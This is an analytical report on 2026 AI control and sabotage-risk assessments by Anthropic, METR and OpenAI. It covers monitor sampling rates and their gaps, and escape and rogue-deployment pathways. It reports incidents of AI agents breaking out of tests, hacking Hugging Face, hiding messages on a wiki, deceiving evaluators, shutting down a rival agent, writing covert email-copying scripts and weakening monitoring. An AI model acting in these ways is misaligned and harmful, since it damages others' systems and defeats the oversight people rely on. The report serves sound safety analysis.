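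Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 is too limited at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, and at carrying out long plans, to do ambitious harm while the safeguards are in place. Without written reasoning, it could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person roughly three minutes. To judge its ability to do long research projects, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

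### What the safeguards contribute

Anthropic describes its safeguards against sabotage as "relatively modest". It requires a human to review code before it is added to shared codebases, protects its model weights and runs some agents in sandboxes. For more than 90 per cent of employees, a monitor also checks at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

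Each check covers everything the agent has done so far in the session, so later checks can catch earlier actions. Suppose that the monitor picks actions independently at a rate of 10 per cent. If an agent does something harmful and then takes 21 more actions, the chance that at least one check includes the harmful action is

*1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90*

or 90 per cent. If the harmful action is the agent's last, the chance is only 10 per cent. The monitor also works after the event, so it helps most with harm that develops slowly or that people can reverse.

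In Anthropic's tests, the monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic attacks and a higher share of the attacks in two smaller sets from outside researchers. It also caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to include sabotage. Those five are the most realistic cases, but five is a small sample. A monitor that catches only 55 per cent of such sessions would still catch all five about 5 per cent of the time.

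Anthropic did not test the whole monitoring process. The monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and another model filtered out common false alarms. A researcher then reviewed AI-written summaries of the rest and read about 20 full transcripts. The recall figures cover the monitor but not the filter or the researcher, so the share of sabotage that someone at Anthropic would notice could be much lower. Anthropic argues that it does not need to catch every attempt, because a few clear cases could lead it to restrict the model or withdraw it from important work.

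Anthropic divides the risk into eight pathways and rates how much each type of evidence reduces it. The table compares two of those ratings with the verdicts in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Anthropic's claim that each pathway adds little risk.

| Pathway | Evidence that the model lacks the motive | Monitoring and related safeguards | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
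| Widespread underperformance on safety research | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Hidden flaws in code for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Strong | Moderate | Mostly agrees |
| Escape to outside computers | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Moderate | Weak | Agrees |
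| Sabotage at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Manipulation of government decisions | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |

Monitoring is not a strong factor in any pathway, and it never counts for more than the evidence about motive. The "very low" rating therefore depends mostly on evidence that Opus 4.6 would not attempt sabotage, or could not do it subtly. The rating provides little evidence about how well the safeguards would contain a capable model with dangerous goals.

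The rogue deployment pathway has the weakest support, with no strong factor. Anthropic acknowledges that a single successful launch could have serious consequences, so it can't rely on catching the model at a later attempt. It argues in part that computing power is scarce and many employees might notice if some went missing, but it counts this as only a weak factor. METR still agreed that the risk was low, which is consistent with what its Frontier Risk Report from the same period found about large rogue deployments.

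### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to count that record as evidence, but a developer deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy internally would not yet have it.

METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected that models could recognise this. It wanted Anthropic to measure how often they did and how it affected their behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. It caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

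This doubt affects the three pathways where Anthropic relied most on the model's lack of motive, which are also the three where METR only "mostly" agreed. If the alignment tests are less sensitive than Anthropic believed, little else supports its argument about underperformance in research, because it rated monitoring there as weak.

METR also found very little evidence that put an upper limit on Opus 4.6's abilities. In the staff survey, 5 of the 16 employees first said that the model could replace an entry-level researcher or probably would be able to soon. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but was unsure how much this mattered. It also wanted stronger tests of the model's ability to reason without showing it, because preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written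 reasoning was switched off.

METR recommended that Anthropic extend its Claude Code monitoring from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of actions. It also recommended testing the monitoring and code review by having people try to defeat them.

The public version of Anthropic's report has five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read the unredacted text and judged that publishing these passages would have added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms because of what it learned. This private correspondence matters more to outside readers than the redactions, because they have to trust METR's judgement on those points.

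Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review but didn't. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic revised its own report in response to an early draft of the review, which led METR to withdraw two of its significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers consult its review of the original February version, where those criticisms still appear.

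Anthropic and METR both relied on a clean security record that turned out to be incomplete, which undermines part of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic wrote that its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later revealed that the company had missed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in doesn't show that the model had hidden goals.

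### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic also included the sabotage pathways in a wider risk report, the first under a new version of its safety policy. In July, it still rated the risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, and kept it there in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The August report mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, so its higher rating doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic changed its mind about the models it assessed earlier. Anthropic didn't say what probability it meant by "very low" in its report on Opus 4.6, so outsiders can't calculate how much the risk has grown.

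Anthropic raised its risk assessment by one level largely because of test results, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. Results from cybersecurity evaluations also contributed, though Anthropic withheld some of the details. Anthropic designed these extreme situations to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they show what Mythos 5 might do but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

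The August report also distinguishes more clearly between kinds of misalignment. Anthropic claims that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Control measures are most needed in this last case, because the alignment tests have by definition missed the problem.

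Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance that a model has severe misalignment of this sort, and "somewhat likely" means that the safeguards would prevent catastrophe 60 per cent of the time. If such a model would otherwise always cause a catastrophe, the risk is

*0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.008*

or 0.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a low overall risk can coexist with safeguards that fail 40 per cent of the time. The low figure comes mostly from confidence about the model's aims. If the chance of severe misalignment were really 10 per cent, the risk would be 4 per cent with the same safeguards.

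Anthropic lists several ways its argument could be wrong. One is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which was METR's main concern in the spring. METR reviewed the misalignment section again in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

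In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic says it issues risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The October disclosure covers less severe behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on access to data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but this is hard to check because it withheld the organisations' names and some other details.

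Anthropic's commitment to outside review is also fairly loose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that under the policy the company will only "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of its risk reports. He argues that the whole policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

### OpenAI's proposed safety cases

On 29 September 2026, while training of its most capable models was on hold, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers write a safety case before carrying out frontier reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and blocking a run if evaluation awareness exceeds a set limit.

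Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Executives responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

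These rules address several of the failures of the summer, when staff investigated warnings but let the work continue. Giving each reviewer a veto helps if they notice different problems, but if they all rely on the same document, an omission could mislead every one of them. The named reviewers would also all work for OpenAI.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They would have covered the escape of 20 September, but probably not the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. They also would not have covered the October monitoring incidents, which led OpenAI to plan separate safety cases for its monitoring.

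OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought full implementation would be far better than current practice but did not know whether it would be enough.

OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases as a process, but it appears not to have published a completed one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October, two days after the proposal. It had first overhauled its security and run tests in which AI agents tried to break out. Encouragingly, the tests found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. But without the safety case, outsiders can't tell how much remaining risk OpenAI accepted or what it assumed.

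Those assumptions can easily be wrong. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Before that review, OpenAI might in good faith have written a safety case that claimed complete monitoring.

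On 1 December, OpenAI proposed a related industry-wide rule that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds an agreed level of capability. For the first limit, the main test would be how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the rule. OpenAI would set the limits partly using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the limit.

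### What other developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more about their internal safeguards than most developers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, checked whether eight companies had published plans to control misaligned models. The table adds the main evidence since then.

| Developer | Public control plan in November 2025 | Later evidence |
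|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found, but a promise to explain how it reduces misalignment risks | Risk reports, with figures for monitoring coverage and recall |
| OpenAI | None found, but a list of possible safeguards | Figures for monitoring coverage and cost; incident reports |
| Google DeepMind | Early sketch without technical details | Part in METR's Frontier Risk Report |
| Meta | None found | Part in METR's Frontier Risk Report |
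| xAI | None found | — |
| DeepSeek | None found | — |
| Z.ai | None found, but emergency measures described in a survey | — |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found | — |

Google DeepMind's sketch relied on automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and left open what to do once models could reason in ways that monitors couldn't follow. An earlier version of the company's framework had been more demanding, calling for a safety case showing that deployment would be safe even if the model tried to undermine human control.

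A company with no public plan may still have safeguards. When the institute found no public plan at OpenAI, the company's monitor for internal coding agents had probably been running for about a month. Meta had no public plan either, but it told METR about its internal monitoring a few months later. Z.ai told the institute that it could roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and that it had rehearsed its emergency response. Those measures would help after an incident, but they don't show that anyone monitors Z.ai's own agents.

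There is little public evidence about what safeguards xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have. They may have none, or they may have the same ones as Anthropic or OpenAI. An estimate of the industry's overall risk has to allow for both possibilities, and the companies that publish the most are unlikely to be typical.

Regulators may know more than the public about internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a description of how developers use a model, including to build and test other models. But neither specifies exactly what developers should disclose about internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to both sets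 of rules, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. The disclosures would include how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 provides more of the proposed information about safeguards than OpenAI's publications do, because it includes recall figures and identifies where monitoring is missing.

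Publishing too much could help competitors, or help a misaligned model avoid the safeguards. The same paper therefore suggests giving the public summaries and showing the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Even a summary needs numbers to be useful, because a company can truthfully say that it monitors its internal coding agents whether it checks a small share of their actions or nearly all of them. In early 2026, Anthropic's monitor checked at least 10 per cent of most employees' Claude Code actions, while OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic.

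## Whether the risk from present systems is largely addressed

People who think the risk of losing control is largely addressed may believe either of two claims. The low-risk claim is that today's AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. The safeguards claim is that they are unlikely to do so because monitoring, sandboxes and other control measures would stop them. The low-risk claim could be true without the safeguards claim, since today's models might lack the ability or inclination to cause a catastrophe.

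A year without a catastrophe doesn't show how much of the risk safeguards have removed. If the chance of a catastrophe this year would be 1 in 1,000 without safeguards and is 1 in 2,000 with them, they have removed only half of the risk. If the chance would be 1 in 5 without safeguards and is again 1 in 2,000 with them, they have removed 99.75 per cent of it. The remaining risk is equally low in both cases, so the year will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe whichever is closer to the truth.

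### Who makes each claim

The low-risk claim has wide support, even among people who are alarmed about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable loss of control, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). That judgement dates from February, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. In September, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that "rogue" agents were still "far from causing serious harm". That same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year, which implies he didn't think one could do so yet. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, on his thezvi blog, that AIs capable of overthrowing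 governments might or might not arrive within a year.

Some sceptics accept the low-risk claim for reasons that don't depend on how good the safeguards are. They think AI is very unlikely ever to cause human extinction. Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer, called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared it to the risk that hostile aliens might land tomorrow (interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*). Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

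The most alarming estimates are mainly about future systems. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI "on the current path". Someone could accept both estimates and still think the systems in use this month are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

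Hardly anyone claims outright that current safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* comes close. It stresses that the models in the July intrusion were operating "under reduced safeguards" and that such models are dangerous "absent sufficient safeguards", but it does not say that OpenAI's current safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's August risk report is more explicit, but it rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to work against unknown, pervasive misalignment.

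Coxon rejects the safeguards claim. In October he told New York City lawmakers that developers can't prevent models from developing their own goals, and that "we don't have the safeguards to prevent them from acting on these goals", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen takes a milder view, and thinks the safety case for current models relies significantly on their limited capabilities and will have to rely more on control and alignment as models improve.

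In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that keeping control of AI does not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They now think that technical and policy measures to prevent loss of control are urgent, and that controlling agents is not a solved problem. They remain cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with what agents can do.

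### No catastrophe so far

OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report quoted in *Is This the Singularity?*. None is known to have caused a catastrophe. Hanania (2026) argues in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* that dangerous technologies usually show their dangers quickly. People died as soon as cars, aeroplanes and railways came into use, and he thinks that if AI were that dangerous, there should be clearer signs by now.

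The obvious objection is that a clean record says little about rare events. Suppose that each incident has the same chance *p* of turning into a catastrophe. The chance that *n* incidents all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that fits a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05. With that value of *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *n* incidents is

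*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95*

or 95 per cent. This is true whether *n* is ten or ten million. A clean record therefore can't, by itself, rule out even a very high chance of catastrophe over the next equal number of incidents. Few people think the chance is anywhere near that high, but they need other evidence to justify their confidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue, as part of their continuity hypothesis, that the behaviour of the agents in recent incidents became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding it and could do little harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small. If harm keeps growing gradually, moderate disasters should come before extreme ones, and companies will have time to respond. In that case, the lack of even a moderate disaster is more reassuring than the calculation suggests.

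However, known incidents are the ones that agents failed to hide, so an agent that concealed its actions well would be missing from the evidence for continuity. Outsiders can take months to notice even agents that leave public traces. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI's agents started a message board on an obscure German wiki in May, and that a team of researchers found it more than three months later, with about 18,000 messages between the agents.

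Hanania's historical argument works best for technologies that kill a few people at a time. Nuclear power had been in commercial use for about thirty years before Chernobyl. Smaller accidents had come first, as the continuity hypothesis would predict, but they didn't prevent the larger one. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the attack's outside investigators, makes a similar point about AI, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

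### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

Hanania also compares the summer's incidents to crash tests in which the carmaker removed the seatbelts, airbags and automatic braking. Many of the dummies "die", but that doesn't show that cars are inherently unsafe. Most of the known break-ins similarly happened during hacking tests, with the filters off.

The main problem with this analogy is that crash tests take place on a closed track, while these tests damaged other people's property. Developers also regularly test models without some of their safeguards, so the risk from such testing is part of the risk from present systems. Some of the failures also happened outside hacking tests. OpenAI's September escape happened in training while a monitor was running, and in October its agents weakened monitoring during routine engineering work.

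A defender of the safeguards could reply that developers need to turn off only the filters to measure what a model can do, and can leave isolation and monitoring in place. Many security specialists think isolation and monitoring would have been enough in July. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from attacks by people. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* also considers the attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. Hugging Face's response supports this view to some extent, since its security staff noticed the attack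 and locked the agents out without knowing whose they were.

"Perfectly" is probably too strong. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that the agents got out using at least one previously unknown software vulnerability, which nobody could have patched beforehand. But good security is designed to limit what an attacker gains from any one flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the specialists that known control methods would have prevented the intrusion.

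If the specialists are right, the danger was preventable, but a safeguard that OpenAI could have used and didn't provided no protection. Suppose that a developer's safeguards stop 99 per cent of serious attempts wherever they operate, but cover only 90 per cent of its agents' work. If attempts are spread evenly across that work, the share that gets through is

*0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109*

or about 11 per cent. Making the safeguards ten times less likely to fail where they operate would reduce this only to about 10 per cent. Extending the original safeguards to 99 per cent of the work would reduce it to about 2 per cent. Evidence that a safeguard works when it is on therefore says little about the overall risk unless the developer also keeps it on.

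Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still see the incidents as mainly a security problem, and expect extra investment in control to do more good than extra investment in alignment.

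Mowshowitz is less optimistic that better security will be enough. He argues that developers will always make mistakes, such as giving agents impossible tasks, so a safety plan has to work despite them. He also argues that developers train agents to be persistent because persistence is useful. He approved of many of the repairs OpenAI announced in August, but thinks that fixing one kind of misbehaviour after another won't work for much longer. Staff at Redwood Research who weren't involved in the investigation add that developers deliberately train agents to work together, which can lead to unauthorised coordination.

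Defenders can reply that a developer doesn't have to avoid every failure if it can recover from each one. In March, before the summer's incidents, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quoted the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as arguing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects progress to be too gradual for any one new model to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. The events of 2026 support them so far, because people recovered from all of the many known failures.

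Learning from failures also requires a company to take them seriously. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz argues that no frontier developer has a deep enough safety culture, although he credits Anthropic with considerable effort. He discusses David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz says Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as doom-mongering.

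### Test scores and power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This is reassuring because an agent seeking only a good score has little reason to keep control of a compromised network after the test, unlike an agent seeking power. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that even the word "rogue" treats the agents too much like people and obscures other important issues.

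But agents can do serious harm without seeking power. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, the software engineering researcher Karthik Vaidhyanathan says that an agent told to reduce a company's computing costs might shut down systems the company needs if nobody restricts its permissions. Ramarao Kanneganti, the chief technology officer of an AI company, adds in the same article that giving an agent information is very different from giving it authority. On their view, the possible damage depends heavily on the agent's permissions.

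In July, however, the agents took authority that nobody had given them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this a "significant" loss of control, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who says he speaks only for himself, thinks the attack was closer to an AI takeover than the agents' motive suggests. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes it as following almost the same course as a takeover attempt. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

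Cotra's figure describes how far the agents got, not how likely a takeover was. The remaining steps might have been much harder than those the agents had already taken. To complete a takeover, they would have had to keep control while people who knew about them tried to remove them. They got as far as they did while nobody at OpenAI realised what they were doing, and they apparently couldn't stop staff from shutting the runs down. This is good reason to think the risk of a takeover in July was low, even if Christiano is right about how similar the attack was to one.

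Still, although the agents' only goal was a good score, their actions were not modest. Even when they had the answers, they kept trying to find out how the scorer worked. An agent that is never sure it has succeeded could keep seeking more access for as long as it runs.

Some of the misbehaviour that developers have disclosed is also hard to explain as cheating on a test. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context (the text it was working from) was reset, though it never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure of the cause, but thinks the behaviour might come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. The case shows that developers can't always tell what an agent is trying to do, which makes arguments based on agents'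 motives less secure, but it is not evidence that this agent wanted power.

### Faster detection and who reports it

OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape in about 15 minutes, whereas it took more than 11 days to detect renewed internet access in July. This is a large improvement over what experts found the year before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants worked through an imagined loss of control at a frontier developer. The exercises suggested that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

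Most of the evidence for the improvement comes from OpenAI itself. NPR reports that outside researchers have found further incidents, which they say the company knew about and kept quiet. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' use of the German wiki for many months before it became public. If so, OpenAI was better at detecting such incidents than outsiders realised, and less open about them.

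Defenders can point out that OpenAI has published many embarrassing failures, including six in September, though it could probably have said less. Platformer notes that nothing required the company to give so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. This openness is a reason to believe that the reported incidents happened roughly as described, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's monitors catch most incidents, because even an honest company can't report what it failed to notice.

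Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the deeper problem is that nobody can force a company to behave well. In an interview republished by The Indian Express, he complained that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents, for which there is "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". In its strongest form, his argument holds even if OpenAI is honest. If the risk is low because a company chooses to run its safeguards, the risk could rise whenever the company is in a hurry, and the public might not find out.

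"No requirements" is an exaggeration, because California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries, but those summaries are unlikely to show whether a monitor was running on a particular weekend. Khlaaf argues that closer inspection is possible despite commercial secrecy, since the nuclear and aviation industries also have intellectual property to protect and still allow outsiders to examine their systems.

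Fast detection also achieves little without a plan for what to do next. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports that Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices, found that few leading developers had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control.

### What would change people's minds

Cotra and Christiano disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about how close the July agents came to causing serious harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether present agents could keep control of a system while people were trying to remove them. A developer could test this by having its real security team defend a sealed copy of its own network. Cotra and Christiano should become less worried if the team repeatedly removed the agents within hours, while Kapoor and Narayanan should become more worried if the agents held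 on for days against a full effort to remove them.

A different experiment would separate the claim that the risk is low from the claim that safeguards keep it low. Developers could give agents the same realistic tasks in a sealed environment, with and without the usual safeguards, and count how often the agents succeed in doing something seriously harmful. If they rarely succeed even without safeguards, the risk is low mostly for other reasons. If they often succeed without safeguards and almost never with them, the claim that safeguards keep the risk low becomes much more plausible.

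People who find the agents' motive reassuring should change their minds if an agent outside an artificial test takes either of the steps that Christiano found missing, for example by working against the staff trying to stop it or by continuing to gather access after it knows its task is finished. Critics should be somewhat reassured if agents that come across valuable credentials consistently leave them alone after finishing their work.

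The continuity hypothesis depends partly on how many incidents go unnoticed. Outsiders could help to estimate this by searching separately for incidents and comparing their list with the developer's. Suppose that a developer knows of 40 incidents and that outsiders find 10. If 8 of the outsiders' 10 are already on the developer's list, the developer has probably found about 80 per cent of all incidents, and the total is about

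*40 ÷ 0.8 = 50*

incidents. If only 2 of the 10 are on its list, it has probably found about 20 per cent, and the total is about 200. This method assumes that the incidents outsiders find are no easier or harder for the developer to detect than the rest. An auditor would also need a copy of the developer's list before the outsiders published theirs, so that the developer couldn't claim afterwards to have known all along.

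Khlaaf and Mowshowitz both blame OpenAI for the July failures, but the security specialists' argument gives more reason to hope that ordinary engineering can prevent another. That depends on companies consistently using the safeguards they already have. Outside assessors could make unannounced checks over several months, including at weekends and just before major releases, to see whether isolation and monitoring are running on every test. Mowshowitz should have more confidence in the companies if they are, but if assessors find another hacking test running without a monitor, the specialists should have less confidence that developers will use the methods they recommend.

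## Whether the safeguards will hold for more capable systems

A safeguard that contains today's models can fail on more capable ones. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) relays Axios reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models much more capable than the ones they sell. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that researchers had not yet found technical ways to control the most advanced systems. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others doubt it and suggest that the companies stop training new models.

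Anonymous sources can't show how many employees hold each view, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards will improve fast enough. The risk stays level only if their improvement offsets both the models' growing ability to defeat them and the growing amount of work the models do.

### Models guarding models

In August OpenAI wrote that it expected models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It considers this crucial because monitoring, alignment and security would then improve as the models do. The company is investing in models that continuously test its research environment with simulated attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it introduced a model in November to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes, and trained it to stay within the scope that researchers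 set.

Developers have an advantage because they can search for flaws first. If a model finds 95 of a sandbox's 100 serious flaws and the developer repairs them, most of the flaws that an equally capable agent could find will be gone. The danger arises when a new model can find some of the remaining five. The developer could have the new model search the sandbox before using it there for other work, but would then have to trust an unproven model to report everything it found.

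Monitors present the same difficulty. One built on the newest model is the most capable available, but it may share the faults of the agents it watches. Let *q* be the chance that a shared fault makes every copy overlook a harmful attempt, and let each of *k* monitors otherwise miss 1 attempt in 10 at random. The chance that all of them miss it is

*q + (1 − q) × 0.1ᵏ*

If all monitors miss the same 2 per cent of attempts (*q*), and each independently misses 1 in 10 of the rest, one monitor misses 11.8 per cent of all attempts, two together miss 3.0 per cent and three miss 2.1 per cent. Adding more monitors cannot bring the figure below 2 per cent. A more capable monitor would improve on the 1 in 10 but might leave *q* unchanged. Older models, or another company's, would probably share fewer faults with the agent, but they may also be less capable than it is, and that gap widens if each generation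 improves by more than the last.

Developers also have no good way to measure *q*. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

### The price of readable reasoning

So far, monitors have worked much better when they could read agents' written reasoning. In METR's experiment, monitors without access to it missed 2.4 times as many cases. OpenAI research published in November 2026 found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

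Capability only partly explains why reasoning becomes less readable. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers also point to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and it is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Developers can therefore keep some readability by spending more on computing, though a company that answers millions of requests has a strong reason not to, especially if its competitors don't.

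The researchers caution that a model that can alter its written reasoning does not necessarily intend to deceive. In some of their tests, models that were better at altering their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. This finding is less reassuring for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi notes evaded monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

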